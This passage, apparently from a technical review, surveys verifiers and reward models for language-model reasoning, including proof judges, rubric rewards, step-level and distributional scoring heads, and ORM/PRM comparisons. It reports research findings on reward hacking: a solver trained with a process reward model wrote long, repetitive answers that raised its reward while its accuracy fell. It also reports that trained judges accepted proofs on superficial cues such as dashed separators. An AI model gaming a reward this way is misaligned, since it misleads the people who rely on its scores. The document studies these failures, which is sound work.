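and its explanation should not change with the labels either. The judges substantially adapted their verdicts and explanations to the labels. They did better when they had to write notes with quotations from the source first, and then score the summaries from those notes without changing them. The experiment used summaries, so it shows that written reasons can follow irrelevant cues but not how often this happens with proofs.

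A clearly written rationale doesn't help readers much in spotting a wrong verdict. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, most rationales for wrong verdicts were coherent arguments for those verdicts. Annotators could tell the judge's verdict from 87% of these rationales and inferred the correct one from only 2%.

A judge can also reach a correct verdict without doing the work to justify it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), reviewers found this in 30–75% of a weak judge's correct rejections, depending on the debate format.

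Training a judge on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied judges that choose the better of two responses to a user. They broke human explanations into separate points and measured what share of them a judge also gave. Even the best models gave only about 40%. Training that rewarded only the right choice lowered one judge's share from 25% to 21%. It also raised the proportion of the judge's reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other, from 18% to 62%.

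Multiplying the reward for the verdict by a reward for the reasons, much as DeepSeek does, raised the share to 37%. It also improved the verdicts. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, the larger of two models scored 82.0% with this reward and 75.7% when trained on verdicts alone. Rewarding only the reasons failed because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted them. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with people, so a judge could lose credit for a valid reason that no person had listed. On creative writing, which was not in the training data, the new reward raised agreement only from 24% to 25%, while training on verdicts alone lowered it to 17%.

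### Stricter judging without better mathematics

A proof verifier can also improve its verdicts by becoming stricter, without understanding the mathematics better. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, found signs of this when they trained Qwen3-30B on about 3,000 human-graded proofs. They compared a general prompt, a tolerant one that allows small errors, and a strict one that requires rigorous justification for every step.

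The table covers 204 proofs from 2025 competitions and a set of solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Precision is the percentage of accepted solutions that are correct, and recall is the percentage of correct solutions that the judge accepts. A solution to a numerical problem counts as correct if its final answer is correct, even if its reasoning is flawed. Each verdict is the majority vote of five judgments.

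| Prompt | Training | Proofs, precision | Proofs, recall | Answers, precision | Answers, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | None | 18.3 | 99.9 | 58.2 | 74.9 |
| Tolerant | None | 22.9 | 100.0 | 60.4 | 67.4 |
| Strict | None | 57.6 | 87.1 | 64.9 | 15.5 |
| Tolerant | Reinforcement learning | 54.0 | 94.6 | 62.6 | 17.2 |
| Strict | Reinforcement learning | 49.7 | 95.8 | 66.3 | 22.7 |

The untrained judge's performance depended heavily on its prompt, as it did for the untrained models in the ThinkPRM experiments. Reinforcement learning removed most of the difference between the tolerant and strict prompts, but it only brought the tolerant prompt up to about the level the strict prompt had reached without training, with F1 scores of 68.8 and 69.3 on the proofs.

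The numerical problems show more clearly what the judge had learned. Half of the solutions had the right answer. With the tolerant prompt, training cut the share of right answers that the judge accepted from 67% to 17%. The precision figures imply that the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from about 44% to 10%. Both shares fell by roughly three quarters, whereas a judge with a better grasp of the mathematics should have rejected mainly wrong answers. Some solutions with right answers have bad reasoning, so not all of the extra rejections were mistakes, but precision rose by only 2 points, which is within the margin of error.

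Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the judge learned to recognise signs of a poor proof, such as missing justifications. The training data made such shortcuts possible. On test proofs from the same collection, they tried a rule that accepts a proof only if it contains a line of three dashes and its problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". The rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. Models often fail at geometry, and the OpenAI reasoning models that wrote many of the correct proofs tended to separate sections with dashes.

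Checking each step separately did not help either. gpt-oss-120B accepted a proof only if it accepted every step, so one false alarm was enough to reject a valid proof. On another set, this rule raised precision from 74% to 89% but lowered recall from 79% to 36%.

Stronger judges still made mistakes. GPT-5 accepted seven of 48 proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, although all 48 had critical errors. Giving it a reference solution or taking a majority vote of five did not fix this. Accepting about 15% of invalid proofs does the most harm when valid proofs are rare. At that rate, if one proof in 50 is valid and the judge accepts every valid one, only about 12% of the proofs it accepts will be valid.

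### AdvancedMathBench: grading the stated errors

Most tests of proof verifiers score only the verdict. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) also grades the verifier's reasons. It contains 888 model-written proofs in undergraduate and doctoral-level mathematics. Experts marked errors throughout each proof and separated fatal ones from those that a small correction would fix. ProcessBench marks only the first error, which in a long proof may be a harmless slip.

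A meta-verifier, gpt-oss-120B, compares each critique with the experts' notes. It agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time. Its task is easier than that of DeepSeek's meta-verifier, which is not given expert notes. It can also penalise a critique for missing an error, because the notes list the errors.

The table gives results for judging the verdict alone and for judging the verdict and the reasons together. The score combines accuracy on valid proofs with accuracy on flawed ones, as the ProcessBench score does.

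| Verifier | Flawed proofs rejected | Rejected for sound reasons | Score, verdict only | Score, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 73.3% | 55.1% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 54.4 | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 38.7% | 32.0% | 55.0 | 47.9 |

Requiring the reasons for a rejection to match the experts' notes lowered the eleven verifiers' scores by 9.0 points on average. In about a fifth of the correct rejections, the reasons did not match. The scores are low partly because Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which an earlier verifier had given inconsistent verdicts.

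The verifiers failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but also most of the flawed ones. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs in the error analysis, nearly always because it treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious mistake. Models that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting flawed ones, but they were not better at judging proofs overall.

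Kong and colleagues then trained their own verifier and tested its verdicts on 94 held-out proofs. Rewarding only the verdict raised its score from 61.5 to 66.4, and rewarding the reasons as well raised it to 69.0. The second gain supports rewarding reasons, but 2.6 points on 94 proofs could be chance. Balancing the data made a larger difference. Extra expert-graded proofs, most of them flawed, had made the verifier too harsh and lowered its score to 66.4. Adding about 1,200 repaired proofs as valid examples raised it to 79.1.

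A final rule accepted a proof only if all eight checks accepted it, which brought the score to 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. Mahdavi and colleagues had noticed that at least one of several judgements often identifies the mistake, even when most miss it. Requiring unanimity makes that one judgement enough to reject the proof, but a single faulty check can then block a valid proof. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes this kind of failure in a system that searched for proofs of open problems. The system required unanimous approval and treated a technical error during checking as a rejection. It also stored the critiques for later attempts, so a mistaken critique could mislead them.

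### Use in training general models

DeepSeek has since extended generative judging beyond mathematics. According to the technical report for its general model, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company dropped conventional scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Rules and test cases still provide the reward for tasks that are easy to verify. For hard-to-verify tasks, the model being trained also judges the answers, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judging.

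The judge follows rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual way to turn a rubric into a reward. For a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and criteria $c_1, \dots, c_K$ with weights $w_k$, it is

$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $s(c_k, x, y)$ is the judge's score for criterion $k$. A response that fully meets two criteria with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, but fails a third with a weight of 0.2, earns 0.8. The training signal is therefore still one number, although a written judgement produces it.

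DeepSeek claims that this approach gives robust scores and better performance with few human annotations, but in describing the method it mentions neither a comparison with a scalar model nor a separate check of the judge's criticisms. The report is good evidence that a leading developer has made the change, but much weaker evidence that it improved the model.

Other developers have also used judges to train models. According to Mahdavi and colleagues, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 judged its own responses against a rubric during training. Wang and colleagues used their judges to train a Qwen model. It scored 69.1% on the creative-writing part of Arena Hard, a test of responses to users, when its judge had been trained on both verdicts and reasons, and 62.0% when the judge had been trained on verdicts alone.

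*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains its judge only on the parts of the output that a program can check, such as extracted values and the credit for each criterion, and leaves the written reasoning unsupervised. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a rubric-based judge to select training examples for software agents, and leaves using the judge as a reward in reinforcement learning to future work.

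## Richer scoring heads: critiques, distributions and hidden states

DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Other researchers have kept the numerical score but extended the scoring head to use more information. A plain scalar head turns one internal state into one number, which leaves out several kinds of information a verifier could use. The table lists four designs intended to recover this information. Only one scores individual reasoning steps, so good results for the other three do not show that they can find a wrong step.

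| Addition to the head | What a plain head leaves out | What the verifier judges |
|---|---|---|
| A critique before the score | Checks that take more than one reading | Whole responses |
| Linked step scores | How each step's score relates to the final result | Reasoning steps |
| A distribution of scores | Whether raters agree | Whole responses |
| The solver's internal states | What the solver computed while writing | Whole solutions |

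### A critique before the score

Critique-out-loud reward models date from 2024 and combine a written critique with a scalar head. The backbone reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, and writes a critique $v$. The head then reads the internal state $h$ at the end of the critique instead of at the end of the response:

$$r = w \cdot h(x, y, v) + b$$

In the notebook problem, that state also reflects the critique's statement that 45 − 9 is 36. GenRM-CoT benefits in the same way, and its final readout is nearly the same.

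The separate head is mainly useful for learning from preferences. If raters prefer response $y^{+}$ to response $y^{-}$, the usual training loss is the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-})\big)$$

Scores of 1.5 for the preferred response and 0.5 for the other give a loss of 0.31, and swapping the scores raises the loss to 1.31. A preference does not show whether either response is correct, so it provides no obvious "Yes" or "No" training target. For the same reason, success at predicting preferences is only weak evidence that a model can check reasoning.

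### Linking each step to the outcome

With an ordinary PRM, the designer decides after training how to combine the step scores. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) made the combination part of training. Its method, conditional reward modelling (CRM), still uses a scalar head but changes what the output means.

An ordinary PRM reads the earlier steps before it scores the next one, so the claim that most PRMs judge each step in isolation is overstated. However, ordinary PRMs lack a fixed relation between the step scores and the final result.

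CRM's head estimates $q_t$, the probability that the solution goes wrong at step $t$ if it has not gone wrong before. Going wrong here means reaching a point from which the solution can no longer arrive at the correct answer. The probability that the solution is still on course after step $t$ is then

$$S_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t} (1 - q_k)$$

and $S_T$, the value after the last step, is the predicted probability of a correct answer.

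If the head gives the four steps of the notebook solution $q$ values of 0.05, 0.08, 0.60 and 0.05, then $S$ is 0.95, 0.87, 0.35 and 0.33 after each step in turn. The last step is a valid addition, so its own score, $1 - q_4$, is 0.95. A system that used only this score would pass the solution, but $S$ stays low because it cannot rise after the error in step 3.

The loss depends on whether the solution reached the right answer. For a wrong solution, $e$ is the first step at which it went wrong:

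$$L_{\text{right}} = -\log S_T$$

$$L_{\text{wrong}} = -\log(1 - S_T) \;-\; \log\Big[q_e \prod_{t<e} (1 - q_t)\Big]$$

$L_{\text{right}}$ and the second term of $L_{\text{wrong}}$ equal the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the steps up to the first error. The new term, $-\log(1 - S_T)$, teaches the model that a solution failed without specifying where the error is.

The verifier needed the step labels. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of wrong solutions whose error locations were used in training, then had the verifier choose among 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem. Accuracy was 56.6% with all the locations, 55.0% with half, 47.6% with a tenth and 38.2% with none. An ordinary ORM reached 49.2%, so linking the steps to the outcome lowered accuracy when the model had no step labels.

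The labels come from the Math-Shepherd data, so they have the weaknesses of rollout labels. CRM also treats every step in a solution as correct if the final answer is right, so it would learn that cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 is a good step.

When the methods used the same backbone and training data, CRM had a small lead in best-of-N selection. On the MATH-500 test with 128 solutions, an ordinary PRM reached 54.6% and PQM, a method that learns to rank the steps within a solution, reached 55.8%. CRM's lead was larger in beam search. With 100 samples per problem and a verifier built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, CRM reached 64.1% on MATH-500 and the ordinary PRM reached 60.1%. Beam search compares unfinished solutions that take different routes, which is easier when every score estimates the same probability. With a Llama backbone, however, PQM did slightly better than CRM in the same test,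 at 41.3% to 41.0%.

CRM can also supply the reward for training a solver. Each step earns

$$r_t = \log(1 - q_t), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \log S_T$$

so the step rewards add up to the log-probability of success. The next table gives the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics benchmarks after training with different rewards, calculated from the separate results.

| Reward for the solver | Average accuracy |
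|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% |
| PURE (lowest step reward) | 42.2% |
| Check against the correct answer | 43.7% |
| CRM | 48.5% |
| CRM and answer check | 49.7% |

CRM beat the answer check by 4.9 points, or by 2.3 without the two small AIME benchmarks.

When the ordinary PRM supplied the reward, the solver learned to write long, repetitive responses. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. CRM's step rewards are never positive, so repetition cannot add to the total. But this does not fully explain CRM's stability. When Zhang and colleagues used the logarithm of the ordinary PRM's scores, the solver's responses became very short instead, and accuracy on MATH-500 was 71.4%, versus 77.8% for CRM. Using $1 - q_t$ without the logarithm failed in the same way.

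### A distribution instead of one score

A head trained with squared error learns to predict the average score, so its output doesn't show how the scores are spread. Suppose six raters score each of two steps on a scale from 0 to 1. One step is a long calculation that none of them could fully check. The other counts 0 as a natural number, which some mathematicians accept and others do not.

| Step | Six scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
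|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Disputed | 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

A scalar head would ideally return 0.50 for both. With the full distribution, a system could send the first step for a closer check and ask a person which convention applies to the second.

In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built a head that predicts such a distribution for whole responses. They took FsfairX, an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, froze its backbone and replaced its scalar head with a small diffusion model. Diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn to turn random noise into realistic samples. Here each sample is a set of scores for up to 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence.

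In training, the method mixes the true scores $r_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$, and the head learns to predict the noise from the mixture and the backbone's state $h$:

$$r_\tau = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_\tau}\, r_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_\tau}\,\epsilon, \qquad L = \big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(r_\tau, \tau, h) - \epsilon \big\rVert^2$$

$\bar{\alpha}_\tau$ sets how much of the true score remains at noise level $\tau$. The loss includes only labeled attributes. To score a new response, the head starts from pure noise and removes it in 10 steps. Wang and colleagues repeat this 32 times, starting from different noise each time. If similar responses got both high and low scores in training, some samples should be high and others low. A second version learns from preference pairs, using artificial target scores and the Bradley–Terry loss.

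The same method would add little to most PRMs. When each step has one label, right or wrong, the only possible values are 0 and 1, so the mean determines the whole distribution. Separating an uncertain step from a disputed one requires graded scores, ideally from several raters.

On human ratings of helpfulness, the predicted distributions did reflect disagreement between raters. The samples formed separate clusters for 63.2% of the responses that received both low and high ratings, but also for 37.6% of those on which raters differed by at most one point on a five-point scale. A split prediction is therefore only a rough sign that raters disagreed.

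The gain in ordinary accuracy is harder to attribute to the new head. Across five benchmarks covering chat, mathematics, code and safety, the diffusion model trained on attribute scores averaged 66.2. ArmoRM, which Wang and colleagues describe as a scalar model with the same backbone and data, averaged 62.3. But FsfairX with its original scalar head averaged 64.3, and most of the diffusion model's lead over it comes from a single benchmark. Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer scalar model with 8 billion parameters, different training data and a different backbone, averaged 76.9, which exceeds the other scores by much more than any difference from changing the head.

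The paper also says that the diffusion model beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on JudgeBench, but its results table lists 58.6 for the diffusion model, 59.8 for GPT-4o and 64.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The distribution can help a system decide when not to answer. When Wang and colleagues discarded the 30% of decisions where the competing responses' scores overlapped most, accuracy on the rest rose by an average of 2.8 points on tasks with checkable answers. The largest gain was on MATH, where accuracy rose from 50.8% to 57.0%. A scalar model could also abstain when its top two scores are close, so the gain does not by itself show that a distribution is necessary.

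If the system has to choose, it can penalise spread by ranking responses on

$$\mu - 0.4\,s$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the sampled scores and $s$ their standard deviation. In the example above, this gives the uncertain step 0.47 and the disputed one 0.33. In the experiments, the rule raised best-of-N accuracy by less than 0.4 points in every setting.

### Three readouts from the same small models

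A richer head is worth adding only if the plain head limits the verifier's performance. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this by reading judgements in three ways from the same Qwen3 backbones, which ranged from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge received a question, a whole response and one rubric criterion, and decided whether the response met the criterion. GPT-4o provided the reference labels.

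- For the written verdict, the model generates "Yes" or "No" without giving reasons.
- The token-probability readout compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".
- The probe is a scalar head that reads the internal state at the last token. It learns from the GPT-4o labels, while the backbone stays frozen.

The token-probability readout also amounts to a scalar head, but it uses the backbone's existing weights for "Yes" and "No". The probe learns new weights and can use the hidden state from an earlier layer.

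The results below are for science questions. The score averages the F1 for criteria that the response met and the F1 for those it did not. In the last two columns, the backbone was first fine-tuned to produce GPT-4o's verdicts.

| Backbone | Written verdict | Token probability | Probe | Written verdict, fine-tuned | Probe, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 | 0.607 | 0.796 |
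| 1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 | 0.708 | 0.828 |
| 4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 | 0.673 | 0.845 |
| 8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 | 0.642 | 0.861 |

The probe on the smallest model beat the written verdicts of the largest. The backbones evidently hold information about the criteria that their written "Yes" or "No" does not express. For example, one question asked how stars release energy, and a criterion required the answer to explain that fusion converts mass into energy. The response mentioned only the fusion of hydrogen into helium. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's written verdict was that the response met the criterion, but the probe classified the criterion as unmet.

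In the first three columns, only the probe learned from labels, which gave it an advantage. Fine-tuning only narrowed the gap, but the fine-tuned models had learned to give verdicts on a whole rubric at once and were tested on one criterion at a time, which may have lowered their scores. On a second dataset, where every rubric has the same format, the fine-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model did better with written verdicts (0.902) than the original model did with a probe (0.875).

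The choice of threshold may also matter. Xie and colleagues tuned the probe's threshold on separate data but fixed the one for token probabilities at even odds. In its written verdicts, the 1.7-billion-parameter model wrongly accepted the criterion in 33.7% of all decisions and wrongly rejected it in 4.2%. If its token probabilities are also too lenient, a stricter threshold would make decisions based on them more accurate.

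The linear probe did almost as well as a small neural network, which raised the score for the 1.7-billion-parameter model from 0.834 to 0.840 at most. Labels for only 100 questions were enough to reach 0.805. On this task, learning which features of the state to use mattered far more than making the head more complex.

Xie and colleagues then used the judges as rewards for training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643 with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe and to 0.594 with written verdicts from the 8-billion-parameter model, but the confidence intervals of the two final scores overlap. Judging took about ten times as long with the written verdicts. The 8-billion-parameter probe was the most accurate judge on fixed responses, but training with it produced the lowest final score, 0.506. In a sample of eight groups of responses, this probe gave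 nearly the same high reward to every response in a group, which left little difference in reward for the model to learn from.

None of these judges wrote out a check before deciding, so the experiment provides no evidence about GenPRM or other verifiers that do. It also does not test whether a probe can locate a faulty step.

### Reading the solver's internal states

The probe in that experiment reads the internal state of a judge that has processed the finished response. The solver also computes internal states while writing the response, but a text-based verifier does not use them and processes the text from scratch. In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) built a hidden-state reward model that uses the solver's states directly and has only 2 to 3.4 million parameters, depending on the solver.

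HSRM saves the solver's final-layer state just before each step boundary and shrinks it to 256 numbers. A two-layer transformer processes the resulting sequence, so the representation of one step can depend on the others. HSRM then averages the step representations, and a linear layer turns the average into one score for the whole solution.

HSRM therefore reads a solution step by step but works as an ORM. It learns only from whether the final answer is correct. For a problem with a set $P$ of correct solutions and a set $N$ of incorrect ones, the loss is

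$$L = \frac{1}{|P|\,|N|} \sum_{i \in P} \sum_{j \in N} \log\big(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\big)$$

where $s_i$ is the score of solution $i$. This is the Bradley–Terry loss averaged over every pair of a correct and an incorrect solution. It does not rank correct solutions against each other, and problems whose sampled solutions are all correct or all incorrect contribute nothing.

Li and Zhu tested HSRM on four mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3 solvers of four sizes, having it choose among eight solutions to each problem. HSRM matched or beat EORM, a text-based verifier with about 55 million parameters, in 15 of the 16 combinations of benchmark and solver. It nearly matched the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter scorer on GSM8K, but that scorer did better on the harder benchmarks, especially AIME.

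Another test on GSM8K compared inputs for a verifier of about this size. The last column gives the probability that the verifier ranks a correct solution above an incorrect one for the same problem. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Input | Best-of-8 accuracy | Correct ranked above incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the solution | 82.2% | 0.519 |
| Final state only | 86.1% | 0.691 |
| State at each step | 86.3% | 0.714 |
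| State at each step, top four layers | 86.9% | 0.724 |
| Text and states at each step, top four layers | 86.2% | 0.707 |

Most of the benefit comes from the final state, and reading every step adds only 0.2 points of accuracy. The comparison with text is uneven because the text-based verifier had to learn to read mathematics from scratch, while the states come from a 1.7-billion-parameter model that already could. The solver could recompute everything in the states by reading the same text again, so the result shows that reusing them is an efficient way to build a small verifier, not that they hold evidence missing from the written solution.

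HSRM did only slightly better than much simpler rules that need no training, such as picking the shortest solution or the one the solver assigned the highest probability. It beat the best rule in 12 of the 16 combinations, tied in two and lost in two, with an average lead of about 0.6 points. The comparison favours the rules, because Li and Zhu chose the best one for each combination after seeing the results.

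The choice of hidden states matters more when the solver is a reasoning model. With Qwen3-4B in thinking mode on MATH-500, HSRM ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one 67% of the time when it read the whole trace, and 88% when it read only the answer written after the thinking. Li and Zhu suggest that a state in the middle of the thinking may reflect a mistake that the solver later corrects.

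The design needs the solver's internal states, which companies do not usually provide if they offer a model only through an online service. Li and Zhu also trained a separate verifier for each solver. They point to ReProbe, another 2026 system, which uses a solver's internal states to score individual steps during a search.

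## Four kinds of verifier compared across 14 subjects

Most comparisons between scores and written checks cover only mathematics, and many also change the backbone or the training data. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained discriminative and generative ORMs and PRMs on the same backbones and tested them on 14 subjects, from law to engineering. The generative verifiers beat the discriminative ones in mathematics. Across the 14 subjects, the generative ORM was clearly the best, and the generative PRM did no better than the discriminative verifiers.

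### How the four verifiers work

The discriminative ORM scores the whole solution, and the discriminative PRM uses the lowest step score as the solution's score. The generative ORM follows the GenRM recipe. The generative PRM follows the ThinkPRM recipe and stops at the first step it rejects. Both generative verifiers average the results of 16 checks in the mathematics tests and 10 in the others.

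For mathematics, Lee and colleagues trained on PRM800K, with R1-Distill backbones of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. For the wider test, they used MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each, and training data from *VersaPRM*, which consists of 84,098 solutions that Llama-3.1-8B wrote for 5,750 questions. The ORMs' labels come from the answer key. The PRMs' labels come from Llama-3.1-70B, which was given the correct answer and identified the first bad step. It was also instructed to count off-topic or hard-to-verify steps as bad.

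QwQ-32B then wrote four checks of each solution as training examples for the generative verifiers. For the ORM, Lee and colleagues kept a check if its final verdict matched the answer key. For the PRM, the verdicts had to match the labels at every step up to the first error. This left 171,780 checks for the ORM and 94,156 for the PRM.

### Results in mathematics and on MMLU-Pro

In best-of-N selection on GSM8K and MATH, both generative verifiers beat both discriminative ones, and the generative ORM was slightly ahead of the generative PRM. The discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, which did worse than majority voting when it had the smaller backbone.

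The next table gives accuracy on 2,063 MMLU-Pro questions when each verifier chose among 16 solutions. Each verifier was built on a 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model. The last row is calculated from the others.

| Solutions written by | Majority voting | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
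| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% |
| Average | 59.1% | 65.6% | 65.4% | 69.2% | 65.5% |

The generative ORM beats the next best verifier by 2 to 5 points with every generator. This lead is most useful with the 70-billion-parameter generator, where the discriminative verifiers barely improve on majority voting.

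Lee and colleagues conclude that the generative PRM is "not competitive". That is true compared with the generative ORM, but with 16 solutions it matches the two discriminative verifiers on average and beats both on solutions by Gemma and the larger Llama. It falls behind with fewer solutions. With four, it averages 60.9%, compared with 62.1% for the discriminative PRM and 62.5% for the discriminative ORM. It is also about 60 times slower than either of them, which is too much extra time for equal accuracy. The generative ORM is about 114 times slower than the discriminative verifiers.

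The ranking was similar with two 8-billion-parameter backbones, one of which, Qwen3-8B, was not an R1-Distill model. Poor tuning does not seem to explain the PRMs' results either, since different learning rates and adapter sizes raised their accuracy by at most half a point.

Lee and colleagues also tried the MMLU-Pro verifiers on other exams without further training. The generative ORM did best on GPQA-Diamond's science questions. On MedQA (medicine) and LEXam (law), both generative verifiers clearly beat the discriminative ones. The generative ORM beat the generative PRM on SmolLM3's solutions and matched it on Gemma's.

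### Traces that recover from an error

Lee and colleagues propose three causes for the PRMs' weaker results. The first is that PRMs penalize a whole solution for its first error, even if the solver corrects the error later. Suppose step 3 of the notebook solution gives 45 − 9 as 34, but step 4 corrects this to 36 and reaches the right total of 41 dollars. A discriminative PRM that detects the error gives the whole solution step 3's low score. The generative PRM stops checking at step 3, before the correction. An ORM can take the correction into account.

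To test this, Lee and colleagues selected the ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer, which make up 15.3% of all cases. The PRMs did particularly badly on them. Using a 7-billion-parameter backbone instead of a 1.5-billion one improved the ORMs but made the PRMs worse, perhaps because a larger PRM learns more thoroughly to treat everything after an error as wrong.

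The test is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because some of these solutions, like the marble solution, never recover from their error and reach the right answer by luck. All of them have the right answer, so a verifier that accepted everything would get full marks. In the mathematics experiments, Lee and colleagues also trained the ORMs to accept a solution only if all its steps were correct. An ORM that accepts one of these solutions may have recognized the correction or failed to detect the error.

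A further test makes blind acceptance unlikely. Lee and colleagues replaced every step except the last with steps from other solutions, so the right answer now followed irrelevant reasoning. The ORMs' scores fell sharply, and more so with the larger backbone, which shows that the scores depend on the steps. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports that in mathematics and coding, verifiers performed better when given the full reasoning than when given only the final answer.

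Genuine recoveries may be less common than the length of modern traces suggests. *First Try Matters* (2025) separates the reasoning before a model's first candidate answer from the reflection after it. Training on traces with more reflection made the first answer correct more often but did not improve the model's ability to correct a wrong one. This result does not cover corrections made before the first candidate answer, as in the notebook example.

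Better labels could let a PRM give credit for a recovery. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) labels a step wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, but right if it corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) proposes deleting whatever the solver has retracted and judging only the remaining argument. In the notebook example, that would remove the 34 and leave a correct solution.

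Rollout labels have the opposite problem, since they can credit a wrong step when a completion corrects it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to find completions that reach the right answer by explicitly revising the step, and counts them as failures for that step.

### Choosing the right answer or finding the wrong step

As in the Qwen experiments, solutions with a wrong step and a right answer put two uses of a verifier in conflict.

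| Solution | Correct verdict when choosing an answer | Correct output on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, no wrong step | Accept | No error |
| Right answer, wrong step | Accept | The first wrong step |
| Wrong answer, wrong step | Reject | The first wrong step |

Lee and colleagues used ProcessBench only to test whether a verifier could tell if the final answer was right. A PRM that found every first error would get a perfect ProcessBench score, but in their test it would misjudge the 15.3% of cases in the middle row. Their results are therefore evidence about choosing answers. They do not show that the generative ORM, whose training rewards no particular verdict on any step, is better at locating mistakes.

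The ORMs also have an advantage on MMLU-Pro because their training labels record whether the final answer is right, which is also what the test measures. The PRMs learn from labels that another model gave to each step, and then have to predict whether the final answer is right.

The better verdict for the middle row depends on how it will be used. A user who only needs the answer loses nothing if the verifier accepts a lucky solution, but a solver in training would learn from the bad reasoning. *PRIME* (2026) trained solvers with a reward that required sound reasoning as well as a correct answer. Compared with rewarding the answer alone, this raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.2% to 47.1% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

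### How step errors add up

The second proposed cause is the build-up of false alarms over a long trace, which also affects scores on ProcessBench. If a PRM wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, the chance that it passes a fully correct trace of $T$ steps is

$$P(\text{pass}) = 0.98^{T}, \qquad 0.98^{10} \approx 0.82, \qquad 0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

An ORM that wrongly rejected 10% of correct traces, whatever their length, would wrongly reject fewer traces of six or more steps than this PRM. In practice, a PRM's false alarms probably cluster in certain traces, such as those with unusual notation, so more of the long correct traces would pass than if the false alarms occurred independently.

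Lee and colleagues make a similar argument with error bounds. Let $f(x)$ be the true probability that the solution is correct, $\hat{f}(x)$ the verifier's estimate, and $\Delta = \log \hat{f}(x) - \log f(x)$ the error. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{\text{discriminative PRM}}^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{\text{generative PRM}}^2] \ge (\sigma^2 + \tau^2 - 2k\rho)\,T$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{\text{ORM}}^2] \le \tau_{\text{ORM}}^2 + \beta_{\text{ORM}}^2$$

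$\sigma^2$ is a lower bound on the average variance of the random error that each step adds, and $\tau^2$ is the extra variance from sampling a written check. The term $2k\rho$ allows for errors that partly cancel, where $k$ is the maximum number of steps between two related errors and $\rho$ limits how strongly they cancel. For the ORM, $\tau_{\text{ORM}}^2$ is an upper bound on the variance of the random error, and $\beta_{\text{ORM}}^2$ is the average squared bias.

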